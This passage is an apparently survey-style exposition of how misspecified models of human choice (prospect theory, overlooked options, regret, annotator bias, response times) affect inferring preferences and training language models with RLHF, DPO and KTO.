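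Exponential discounting is the only kind under which plans never reverse. An assistant meant to help someone follow a consistent plan would therefore need information that the person's choices don't contain. Attaching rewards to only a few outcomes, as Evans and colleagues did with restaurants, should reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers the case where the model is correct, and they leave the effect of assuming the wrong discount function to future work.

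### Options the person never considered

An observer can also have the right choice rule but be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. Suppose an observer initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer either bag, by 2 units of utility, with β = 1. If the observer believes she saw both, the purchase raises the probability that she prefers the flashy one from 50% to 88%. The probability should stay at 50%, because she would have bought the only bag she noticed whichever one she preferred.

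An observer can detect some errors of this kind. If a person picks something that wasn't on the observer's list of options, the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot then fall back on a safe policy. They simulated the less obvious cases in four 20 × 20 grids with patches of lava and measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

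The median regret was zero for every type of error the researchers tested, because the robot's mistaken beliefs often led to the same route as correct beliefs would have. They also prove that errors can cancel on average when the person would make the same choice from either of two lists of options and the observer is as likely to mistake the first list for the second as the reverse. If one mistake lowers the robot's reward, the opposite mistake raises it by the same amount.

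The worst results came when the person overlooked the best option and each list contained options missing from the other. Regret could then be ten times the maximum for the two most similar types of error.

In another grid, a small error in the robot's model of the person was enough to cause harm. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of these crossed some lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot's regret was 0.67, a third of the reward for reaching the goal.

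### Comparing rival models by their losses

An analyst can estimate the likely damage before a system acts on anyone's behalf:

1. Write down several rival human models. They should differ in the type of error, such as distorted probabilities, habit, a short planning horizon or overlooked options, and not only in its size.
2. As in a model recovery study, simulate people from each model and fit every model to every simulated person.
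3. For each fit, work out what the system would do in the decisions it will really face, and score the results by the simulated person's true utilities.
4. Subtract each score from the score for the correct model. This separates the damage done by a wrong model from the damage done by too little data.

Scoring decisions matters because the size of an error in the utilities may not reflect how much harm it does. In one of the driving tests by Chan and colleagues, the inferred reward weights had a similarity of only 0.35 to the true ones, where 1 means identical proportions. Acting on them still earned 86% of the best possible score, although starting the search from the true weights probably helped.

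In the earlier example, someone values a 5% chance of $100 at $10. They may overweight small chances by mistake, or they may like risk. A system must choose for them between $50 for certain and an even chance of $100. That gamble is worth about $45 to someone who overweights small chances by mistake and about $59 to someone who likes risk. The table shows what each person loses.

| True person | System assumes prospect theory | System assumes expected utility |
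|---|---|---|
| Distorts probabilities by mistake | $0 | $5 |
| Likes risk | $9 | $0 |

Prospect theory is the better assumption only if the analyst is at least about two-thirds sure that the person distorts probabilities. If the sure amount were $30, the gamble would be the better choice under either model, so the analyst wouldn't need to decide between them.

When the losses are large, the analyst can also use the simulations to choose the next question. Here the analyst could ask what the even chance is worth, since the first person would say $37 and the second $59. If the answer were $37, the analyst still wouldn't know whether the distortion is a mistake, and no further question about gambles can settle that.

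## Deciding which departures are mistakes

Suppose an assistant has to choose for someone between a sure $41 and a 50% chance of $100. Her past choices fit prospect theory with a = 0.88 and γ = 0.61. If the assistant keeps her probability distortion, the gamble is worth about $37 to her, so the assistant should take the $41. If it removes the distortion, the gamble is worth about $45, so it should choose the gamble.

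| Chance of $100 | Worth with distortion kept | Worth with distortion removed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 | $3 | $5 |
| 50% | $37 | $45 | $50 |
| 95% | $77 | $94 | $95 |

The distortion changes the dollar valuation most here when the prize is nearly certain. Under the power formula, the difference between the two valuations grows in proportion to the prize, so it is more than $17,000 for a 95% chance of $100,000.

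An assistant also has to decide whether to keep the loss weight λ of the woman who refused a coin flip to win $150 or lose $100. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes how economists increasingly handle such cases by modelling what is good for people separately from the forces that lead them to choose unwisely. Economists disagree about which parts of a person's behaviour reflect what is good for them and which reflect those forces.

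### Correcting the answers

The most direct approach is to treat both the loss weight and the probability distortion as errors and remove them. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) do this in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*. They assume that people should decide by expected utility but answer questions according to prospect theory, so they use prospect theory to correct the answers and then apply expected utility to the corrected utilities and the true probabilities.

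In a standard question, the person states the chance p of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, that would be as good as getting x for certain. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, expected utility implies u(x) = p. Under prospect theory, someone who takes x as the reference point sees the best outcome as a gain and the worst as a loss. Writing w⁺ and w⁻ for the decision weights of gains and losses, their answer implies

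w⁺(p) × [1 − u(x)] = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u(x)

u(x) = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)]

In Wakker and Deneffe's experiment on years of life, this kind of question gave 17 years a utility of 0.70, on a scale where 6 years is 0 and 31.5 years is 1. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, w⁺(0.7) is 0.53, w⁻(0.3) is 0.33 and λ is 2.25, so the corrected utility is 0.42. If people instead took 6 years as the reference point, there would be no losses and the corrected utility would be 0.53. Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff questions, which avoid both distortions, gave 0.50, so either correction is an improvement.

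The correction can change medical advice. Suppose a patient can have an operation that gives a 60% chance of living 31.5 years and a 40% chance of living 6, or refuse it and live 17 years for certain. The operation has an expected utility of 0.60. The uncorrected utility of 17 years is 0.70, which favours refusing the operation, but both corrected values are below 0.60 and favour having it.

There is some reason to think loss aversion is an error when people weigh years of life against health. Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *An Experimental Test of Loss Aversion and Scale Compatibility*, describe a patient who considers 30 years in full health as good as 40 years with a back injury. If someone then asks him how many years with the injury would be as good as 30 healthy years, he should answer 40. A loss-averse patient asks for more than 40, because he now thinks of himself as giving up his health.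 The two questions are logically equivalent, so his answers are inconsistent.

However, a single λ may be the wrong correction. Bleichrodt and Pinto tested 51 students on such questions and found that loss aversion varied from one trade-off to another and most students did not show it consistently. A correction based on the group median would overcorrect some answers and undercorrect others.

Removing λ also assumes that losing money is no worse than failing to win it. If the woman with the coin flip would be miserable for weeks after losing $100, an assistant that corrected her choices would accept the flip and expose her to that risk.

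Probability distortion is harder to defend as a taste, but some philosophers reject expected utility even as an ideal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an entry on its rivals. For example, a cautious person might reasonably give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. This could justify giving a 50% chance of winning a weight of 0.42, but not giving a 5% chance a weight of 0.13, because that overweights the better outcome.

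### Looking for false beliefs

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin propose looking first for evidence that the person has the facts wrong. They infer the person's beliefs from choices where the person's preferences are obvious, then use those beliefs to infer less obvious preferences.

In their example, a woman has just seen a coin land heads three times. She can choose a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, or one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. She picks the second bet, although it pays less on average. Assuming she cares only about the money, she must think tails is now more likely than heads. If she values every dollar equally, she gives tails a probability of at least 54%. This belief that tails is "due" is the gambler's fallacy.

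The woman then chooses between two bets that pay in fruit. She prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. An observer who thought she had the odds right could not explain why she accepts less fruit. But she expects tails, so she must be choosing the first bet for its oranges. She therefore likes oranges more than apples, and an assistant should simply give her oranges.

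Knowing about the mistake also helps an assistant decide which options to show her. With the first coin, she picks a bet worth $102.50 on average and passes up one worth $105. If the assistant instead offered the same bets on a new coin, with the smaller prize in each reduced by $1, she would pick a bet worth $104.50. She would be $2 better off on average, although each bet is slightly worse than before.

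This method treats a decision weight of 0.42 on a fair coin landing heads as a mistake if the person thinks it lands heads only 42% of the time. But in most gamble experiments, the experimenters tell participants the odds. If a participant knows the chance is 50% and still gives it a weight of 0.42, there is no false belief for the method to correct.

For loss aversion, the relevant belief is about how a loss will feel. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which heroin addicts named a price for a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who had just had a dose offered less than those in withdrawal, although all were buying for the same future situation. People may mispredict their feelings about losing money in the same way. If the woman expects to be miserable for weeks but would recover by the evening, her refusal rests on a mistake. Evidence of the mistake would have to come from how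 she felt after earlier losses, because her choices don't contain it.

### Keeping what holds in every situation

The economists Bernheim and Rangel count x as better than y only if the person never picks y when x is available, however the choice is presented. This rule avoids labelling preferences as true or mistaken. An assistant that follows it will never overrule a consistent choice, but may be unable to rank the options when it most needs to.

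The answers Tversky and Kahneman collected show how large the unranked area can be. Suppose someone who responds like their typical student chooses between a coin flip that leaves her with $50 or $120 and one that leaves her with $20 or some larger amount. When she sees all the amounts as gains, she switches to the second flip once the larger amount exceeds $149. If she first receives $70 and then sees the same flips as wins and losses from that starting point, she switches only above $182. Her choices therefore rank the flips when the larger amount is below $149 or above $182, but not in between.

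The same happens with probability weighting. If she values a 50% chance of $100 at $37 in one presentation and $45 in another, the rule does not determine whether she should get the gamble or a sure $41.

Goldin and Reck fill such gaps with the choices of people whom the presentation doesn't affect. Suppose 100 people choose between the gamble and the $41 in both presentations. Forty take the gamble both times, 20 take the money both times, and 40 switch. Two thirds of the people who don't switch prefer the gamble. If those who switch have similar preferences, about 67 of the 100 prefer it. If they don't, the number could be anywhere from 40 to 80.

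People who choose consistently may well differ from those who don't, for instance by being richer or better at arithmetic. For an assistant serving one person who switches, the two-thirds figure is therefore reasonable only as a starting estimate.

### Is there a true preference to recover?

An analyst who corrects someone's choices assumes that the person has consistent preferences underneath their errors. Critics call this approach preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden deny that there is a rational agent inside each person whose preferences the analyst could recover by removing psychological distortions. On their view, $45 is the output of a formula with γ set to 1, and nothing in the person corresponds to it. Srivastava and colleagues similarly propose models that explain preferences without assuming that people store a value for each option.

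This criticism is strongest when the person has no other grounds for a preference. If she has never thought about how much a risk of losing $100 matters to her, she may have no preference about it until someone asks. The criticism is weaker for the gambler's fallacy, since she would presumably want to know that earlier coin flips don't affect the next one.

One alternative is to judge a policy by the opportunities it gives people, so that more options are always better. An assistant that took this view would offer the woman both the gamble and the $41 and let her choose. But Kőszegi and Rabin point out that extra options can do harm. Someone might be happiest when offered only an apple. If candy is offered too, they might choose it because resisting it would make them even less happy, and still be worse off than with the apple alone. Similarly, a person who gives whenever a charity asks may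 enjoy giving, or may give out of guilt and prefer not to be asked. An assistant that decides which appeals to pass on can't tell enjoyment from guilt by looking only at the donations.

### The same errors without risk

If people showed the same "distortions" in tasks without risk, their attitude to risk could not explain them. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tests this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty. The lottery version pays the contents of one box opened at random. The "mirror" version pays the average of all the boxes, which is a certain $22.50, so valuing it at any other amount is a mistake.

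In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. On average, they overvalued mirrors in which few boxes contained $25 and undervalued those in which most did, just as people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. This pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

Loss aversion was 80% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. Oprea measured it with sets of boxes in which half contained a gain and half a loss. If the loss is $10, a mirror, which pays the average of its boxes, makes a profit whenever the gain is more than $10. Someone who insists on a gain of at least $16 therefore turns down a mirror with gains of $14, which would pay them $2 for certain.

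People who showed these patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Oprea concludes that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth, and should not count when judging what is good for people. He doesn't claim that nobody dislikes risk or losses. When students did the experiment for five times the money, the probability pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, but loss aversion was only 54% as strong, so the evidence that loss aversion is a mistake is weaker.

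The result is disputed. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) points out that 75% of the participants made errors on questions about the instructions. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly, but valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports a further reanalysis, in which 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. It attributes most of the errors in valuing mirrors to random answers by these participants.

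Random answers alone could produce much of the pattern. Someone who picks numbers between $0 and $25 at random will average $12.50, which is far too high for a mirror worth $2.50 and far too low for one worth $22.50. Such people would answer randomly in the lotteries too, which would create a correlation between mirror and lottery answers.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that participants made fewer errors on them as they went along. Even among participants who made no errors on the questions, the average valuations of mirrors deviated significantly from the correct ones, and about 75% of the deviations were in the direction prospect theory predicts. His critics had looked at the median, which was at or near the correct value. These findings are compatible because the typical participant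 who understood the rules valued mirrors correctly or nearly so, while those who misvalued them usually erred in the same direction.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with more than 4,000 people, on two other patterns. One is avoiding risk when the stakes are small, and the other is the common ratio effect, in which people change their preference between two prizes when the chances of winning each shrink by the same factor. Both patterns appeared in riskless versions of the tasks, but became much weaker there once the experimenters emphasised the lack of risk or left out the tasks that people had misunderstood. They remained strong in the risky versions. At least for these patterns, finding similar choices with and without risk seems to be poor evidence of a mistake.

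Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, objects to Oprea's interpretation, not his data. Kahneman and Tversky never presented prospect theory as rational, and wrote in 1979 that its departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They also derived it from general principles of perception, which should also apply without risk. Wakker therefore argues that errors in riskless tasks support prospect theory as a description of behaviour. He and Oprea agree that the distortions shouldn't guide policy, but Wakker thinks prospect theory is still needed to remove them.

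### Distortions from uncertainty and limited precision

Enke and Graeber offer an explanation of probability weighting that would make it a by-product of uncertainty. In their account, as Oprea summarises it, people are unsure how to value a gamble, and compensate by moving their answer towards a default. For example, suppose someone gives 73% of the weight to the stated probability and 27% to a default of 0.35:

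decision weight = 0.73 × p + 0.27 × 0.35

Pulling probabilities toward a default in this way turns chances of 5%, 50% and 95% into weights of 0.13, 0.46 and 0.79, close to the 0.13, 0.42 and 0.79 that Tversky and Kahneman's function gives. If this is why people distort probabilities, an assistant that can do the calculation doesn't need the default and should use the true probability.

Enke and Graeber measure "cognitive uncertainty" by asking people how likely it is that their decision was not the best one for them. Oprea found that people who reported more of it showed stronger distortions, both in lotteries and in their riskless mirrors. An assistant can't reliably use such reports to find mistakes, however, because Bernheim and colleagues found that low confidence often has other causes. Some people are unsure whether the gamble will pay off, and others are nearly indifferent between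 the options. In their data, the comparison with riskless tasks identified avoiding small risks as the error, while the confidence reports identified not avoiding them as the error.

A distortion can also be the best a person can do. Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, show that if some noise always affects people's decisions, distortions of value and probability like those of real people come close to maximising reward. In two experiments, they changed the conditions that determine which distortion is best, and people adapted.

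A machine may have reason to remove a distortion even if it helps a noisy decision-maker and so isn't a mistake in the ordinary sense. Bernheim and colleagues therefore prefer to call a choice "improvable" when someone with the same information and goals, but perfect ability to optimise, would choose differently. A shortcut that saves effort may be sensible but improvable. An assistant that copied it would lose some of the benefit of having a computer do the calculation.

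This argument can also extend to the utility curve. *Rationally Selected Utility*, a preprint, proposes that the nervous system can represent only a limited number of reward levels and picks a utility function that uses them well. Suppose a person can distinguish only 20 levels and most prizes are below $20. Using most of the levels for small prizes reduces errors, but it makes large prizes seem more alike than they are. According to the preprint, almost every utility curve found in experiments is close to the best one for maximising average earnings or avoiding errors.

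If that is right, an assistant should also remove the curvature a, which makes the even chance of $100 worth $50. But curvature can also be reasonable, because an extra dollar does less for someone who already has many. This matters little for a $100 prize but a great deal for one that would pay off a mortgage, so an assistant could treat small gambles as worth their average payoff and keep the curvature for large ones.

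### Acting before the question is settled

An assistant doesn't need to be certain whether a distortion is a mistake. Let q be the probability that it is one, and suppose the assistant has to choose between the 50% chance of $100 and a sure amount s. Averaging the two valuations, the gamble is worth

q × $45 + (1 − q) × $37

so the assistant should take the gamble if q is above (s − 37) / 8. With a sure $41, q must be above 0.5. With a sure $44, it must be above 0.875. Outside the range from $37 to $45, the assistant can ignore the question. Averaging in dollars avoids the arbitrary scale of utilities, but it assumes that being wrong by a dollar is equally bad under both accounts.

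Bernheim and colleagues argue that wrongly labelling a choice as improvable is worse than missing one that is, because others can use the label to justify overruling the person. An assistant that agreed would require more certainty than this rule does, keeping the $41 unless it was well above 50% sure that she was making a mistake.

The formula also shows when the assistant should ask a question. If q is 0.5 and the sure amount is $41, either decision loses an average of $2 compared with knowing the answer, which hardly justifies an interruption unless the assistant will make hundreds of similar decisions. If the choice is between $85,000 for certain and a 95% chance of $100,000, the average loss is more than $4,000, and the assistant should ask.

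More gambles wouldn't settle the question, so the assistant can ask her about the rule behind her choices. It could tell her that she tends to treat a 5% chance as if it were 13%, and ask which number it should use. Oprea cites evidence from two papers (Nielsen and Rehbeck; Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball) that people endorse the principles of expected utility even though their choices violate them. Many people would therefore probably tell the assistant to use 5%.

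The assistant can describe the coin flip's outcomes in another way. The woman has $200, so she can keep it or take a flip that leaves her with $350 or $100. If she accepts the flip when it is described this way, the assistant can show her both descriptions and ask which decision she stands by. If she still refuses because she would hate to lose, the assistant has grounds to keep λ.

Her answers may still depend on how the assistant asks. Bleichrodt and Pinto note that helping people form considered preferences requires careful interviews, and that medical staff often lack the time and skilled interviewers to do them. An assistant has more time, but it could talk her into its own view. It can reduce that risk by presenting the two options in random order, repeating the question some weeks later, and asking how she felt after losses she has actually had.

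## Applying the models to comparisons that train language models

An assistant can question its own user, but developers who train a chatbot on human preferences usually work with comparisons from many annotators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), each annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model then learns to score answers. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues explain in *KTO* (2024), training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of

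loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

where x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). This is maximum likelihood estimation under the softmax rule, with β fixed at 1. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the choice has a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the loss would be 1.31.

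The developer then trains the language model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but assumes the same choice rule.

RLHF therefore already uses a parametric model of human choice, although *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) suggests that developers often adopt it without noticing. The model assumes that annotators make no systematic errors, that they all share one set of scores, and that a single rationality parameter, β, applies to every annotator and comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that such scores reflect a particular way of aggregating people's preferences, not a neutral "human preference".

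### What a single β misses

Annotators may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that is hard to spot. With a fixed β, the reward model infers a small difference in reward either way. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates the two cases with the formula

log-odds of A over B = η + β × (r(A) − r(B))

Here β can vary between pairs, and is low when the difference between the answers is hard to notice. The term η is a bias towards one answer regardless of its reward, such as a tendency to pick whichever answer comes first.

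If β varies between pairs, the usual method, which fixes β, can rank answers wrongly even when most annotators choose the better answer in every pair. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and only the difference between B and C is easy to see. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The best-fitting scores with a fixed β are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, because the large majority for B over C raises B's score above A's.

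Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. No single set of scores could explain these votes (p = 0.008), because the preferences were partly circular. But the misfit was small, since the best set lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. Varying attention might not be the cause, because averaging over people with different tastes can also produce circular preferences. The analysis tests how well the softmax model fits and doesn't produce a better reward.

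### Judging decisions by regret

Robots and game-playing agents also learn from comparisons, usually between short clips of behaviour. The standard model assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people prefer the clip with less regret. When actions have predictable results,

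regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the total reward that the best policy would earn from that point on. The difference in regret then takes the place of the difference in total reward in the softmax rule.

Suppose a van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, which is five steps away. In one clip the van drives two steps towards it, and in the other two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first.

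When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues add up how much expected reward each action loses compared with the best available action. By this measure, someone who buys a losing lottery ticket and someone who buys a winning one have made the same mistake.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons identify the best policies if people follow the regret model. Clips of optimal behaviour have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal clips rank highest. These clips show which actions are best in every situation, and any reward function that fits the comparisons must make the same actions best. The comparisons may not determine the size of every reward.

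The standard model has no such guarantee, for three reasons:

- If people choose without error, their choices may not reveal how large a reward is. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has even chances of winning 11 or losing 10. People prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, but they would do the same if the win were 9, when the risky action would no longer be worth taking.
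- Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length. But if the van's −1 per step becomes +1, the best policy is to avoid the destination forever.
- If each clip contains a single step, the comparisons reveal nothing about how much later rewards count.

Language-model training normally treats a whole answer as one step. If the conversation ends there, the regret model gives the same predictions as the standard one, because both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them. The two models differ when the conversation continues, for example when a clarifying question is less useful in itself than a quick answer but leads to a better result two turns later.

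Knox and colleagues tested the regret model on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, whom they taught to judge a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. They learned that reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each step usually cost a dollar or two. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss (lower is better) was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the standard model, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

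The regret model also led to better reward functions. Knox and colleagues divided the preferences into smaller training sets, learned a reward function from each, and measured how well a van pursuing that function would score under the true rewards. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often, although the difference was not significant for the smallest sets. The participants had learned the true rewards beforehand, so the experiment tests the choice rule more than the discovery of unknown preferences.

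### A training loss from prospect theory

Ethayarajh and colleagues' method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), uses prospect theory to design a training loss. It doesn't need comparisons, only a label for each answer as desirable or undesirable. Let π be the language model in training and π₀ the model it started from. The loss is the average over labelled answers of λ_y − v(x, y), where

r(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))
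z₀ = average of r over the answers π would give
v(x, y) = λ_D × σ(b × (r(x, y) − z₀)) if y is desirable
v(x, y) = λ_U × σ(b × (z₀ − r(x, y))) if y is undesirable

and λ_y is λ_D or λ_U to match the label. The quantity r measures how much more likely the answer has become during training, and takes the place of money in a gamble. The reference point z₀ takes the place of what the person already has. If a desirable answer has become twice as likely, r is 0.69. With z₀ = 0.1, b = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, its value is σ(0.059) = 0.515, and its loss is 0.485.

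KTO keeps the reference point and the diminishing sensitivity of prospect theory, but replaces the power function, which made training unstable, with σ. It leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people don't see a language model's probabilities. By default λ_D and λ_U are both 1, so there is no loss aversion.

KTO assumes a human value function, rather than estimating anyone's utility, and trains the language model to score highly on it. Developers choose b, λ_D and λ_U for their effect on benchmarks, and the best values may differ from those that describe people. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave undesirable answers twice the weight of desirable ones, close to Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25, accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. The benchmark doesn't measure how people feel about bad answers, so this drop isn't evidence against loss aversion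 in people.

Comparisons can't determine the prospect-theory values of answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the comparisons and the best policy unchanged. But if the reference point stays fixed, the addition can turn losses into gains, which changes the prospect-theory values.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and in one test it raised accuracy on school mathematics problems to 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for DPO. One explanation Ethayarajh and colleagues offer is that KTO may be less affected by wrong labels. The curve σ flattens at both ends, so answers whose labels conflict strongly with the model have little effect on training, and many of those labels may be wrong.

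### Trusting suspicious labels less

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the usual loss but give each label its own β:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

Here D is a language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k sets how sharply β falls around θ. Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.4 on their larger dataset. With these values, a D of 0.2 gives a β of 0.998 and a D of 0.6 gives 0.002, so the rule almost deletes labels with D well above θ.

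The tests used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 cases on 29 biases. In a typical question, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second can't be more likely, but most people choose it.

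Horter and colleagues reduced each question to one unbiased and one biased answer, then created labels in which the biased answer won three times as often as the unbiased one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often this language model gave the unbiased answer on CogBias.

| Biased labels per unbiased label | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted for bias |
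|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. On BRU, with three biased labels for every unbiased one, adjusting β raised the share of unbiased answers from about 10% to 49.2%. That was 8.3 percentage points above the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions, the difference from the untrained model was not statistically significant.

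These are large effects, but no human annotator took part. The simulated annotators made exactly the errors that the questions were written to trigger, and the datasets define which answer is unbiased. For CogBias, Horter and colleagues also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find cases where the language model's estimates of bias pointed the wrong way, and reversed them. They chose k and θ by how well the result separated biased from unbiased labels, so the method relied partly on knowing which labels were biased.

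It also depends heavily on how accurate the suspicions are. Performance improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the language model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time.

Many real comparisons lack the provably correct answer that the Linda problem has. If an annotator prefers cautious financial advice, a language model might label the preference as loss aversion and discount it, even though the annotator would defend it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

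### Weakening a label or correcting it

Lowering β makes a label count for less but doesn't change which answer it favors. Suppose answer A is better than B by 1 unit of reward and β is 1, but B's confident tone adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing it. The log-odds of choosing A are then 1 − 2 = −1, so about 27 of 100 annotators choose A and 73 choose B. The table shows the reward difference that best fits their choices under four models of human choice.

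| Human model | Inferred r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|
| β = 1 for every label | −1 |
| β = 0.1 for every label | −10 |
| β = 0.1 for labels that favour B, 1 for the rest | +1.8 |
| β = 1, with a bias of 2 towards B | +1 |

Lowering β for every label makes the estimate worse, because the same split then implies a larger difference in reward. A reward model fits many comparisons at once, though, and may never reach a difference of −10. A label with β = 0.1 still pushes the scores towards B, but when the two answers have equal scores it pushes a tenth as hard as a label with β = 1, so other comparisons can outweigh it.

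Horter and colleagues' rule resembles the third row. It gets the direction right because it lowers β only for annotators who picked the suspicious answer, so the other 27 labels outweigh theirs. One of their tests on BRU supports this explanation. When β depended only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, and not on which answer the annotator chose, the language model gave the unbiased answer 9.4% of the time, no better than with a fixed β. When β depended only on the chosen answer, it did so 54.6% of the time. The rule therefore needs some annotators to resist the bias, because if all 100 had chosen B, every label would still favour B.

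Only the directional term in the last row recovers the true difference, but the analyst has to know that the bias is 2. Xing proves that the bias can't be inferred from choices alone, since a difference of −1 with no bias fits them equally well. An experiment can sometimes measure the bias. If annotators favour whichever answer comes first, the developer can show each pair in both orders. With a bias of 0.5 towards the first answer, the log-odds of choosing A would be 1.5 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, and their average is the true difference of 1. If the bias comes from a confident tone, the developer could rewrite both answers in the same style and ask annotators to choose again.

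### Tests on real annotators

Researchers need to know the true reward to check whether a richer model of human choice makes the inferred reward more accurate. Knox and colleagues knew it because they had taught it to their participants. Recent studies of real choices mostly report how well a model fits or predicts those choices.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, studied 55 people who decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Their model allows for shortcuts by transforming each feature of a patient, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", and then applying the softmax rule to the total. Fitted to each person separately, it predicted 90% of new choices in both of their studies. Ordinary logistic regression, which has no shortcuts, predicted 90% in one and 89%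 in the other. The model with shortcuts gave a more readable account of how people chose but was barely more accurate.

Response times may also provide information about preferences. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough, so people choose faster when the difference in reward is large. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a version of this model to learn rewards, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each annotator their own utilities. Both models reduce to the usual softmax model if the analyst ignores the times.

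In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assume less about how people decide. They rank each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give the faster ones larger differences in reward. In simulations, this matched the standard method with 61% to 83% of the data. Their experiments with language models used agreement between annotators, instead of response times, as the sign of a strong preference.

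Evidence from people is mixed on whether response times help. Xing analysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. Consistency also varied sixfold between people, which counts against using one β for everyone. But in the kidney studies, a drift-diffusion model that used response times predicted 89% and 88% of choices, slightly fewer than logistic regression did.

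Neither kind of model can determine what the annotators want. One participant in the kidney study gave a patient with one dependent much more weight than a patient with none, but hardly distinguished between one dependent and two. The participant may believe that a second dependent shouldn't matter, or may have ignored the number to save effort. A hospital system that learned from these choices would need to ask which explanation is right before applying the same rule to a patient with five dependents.
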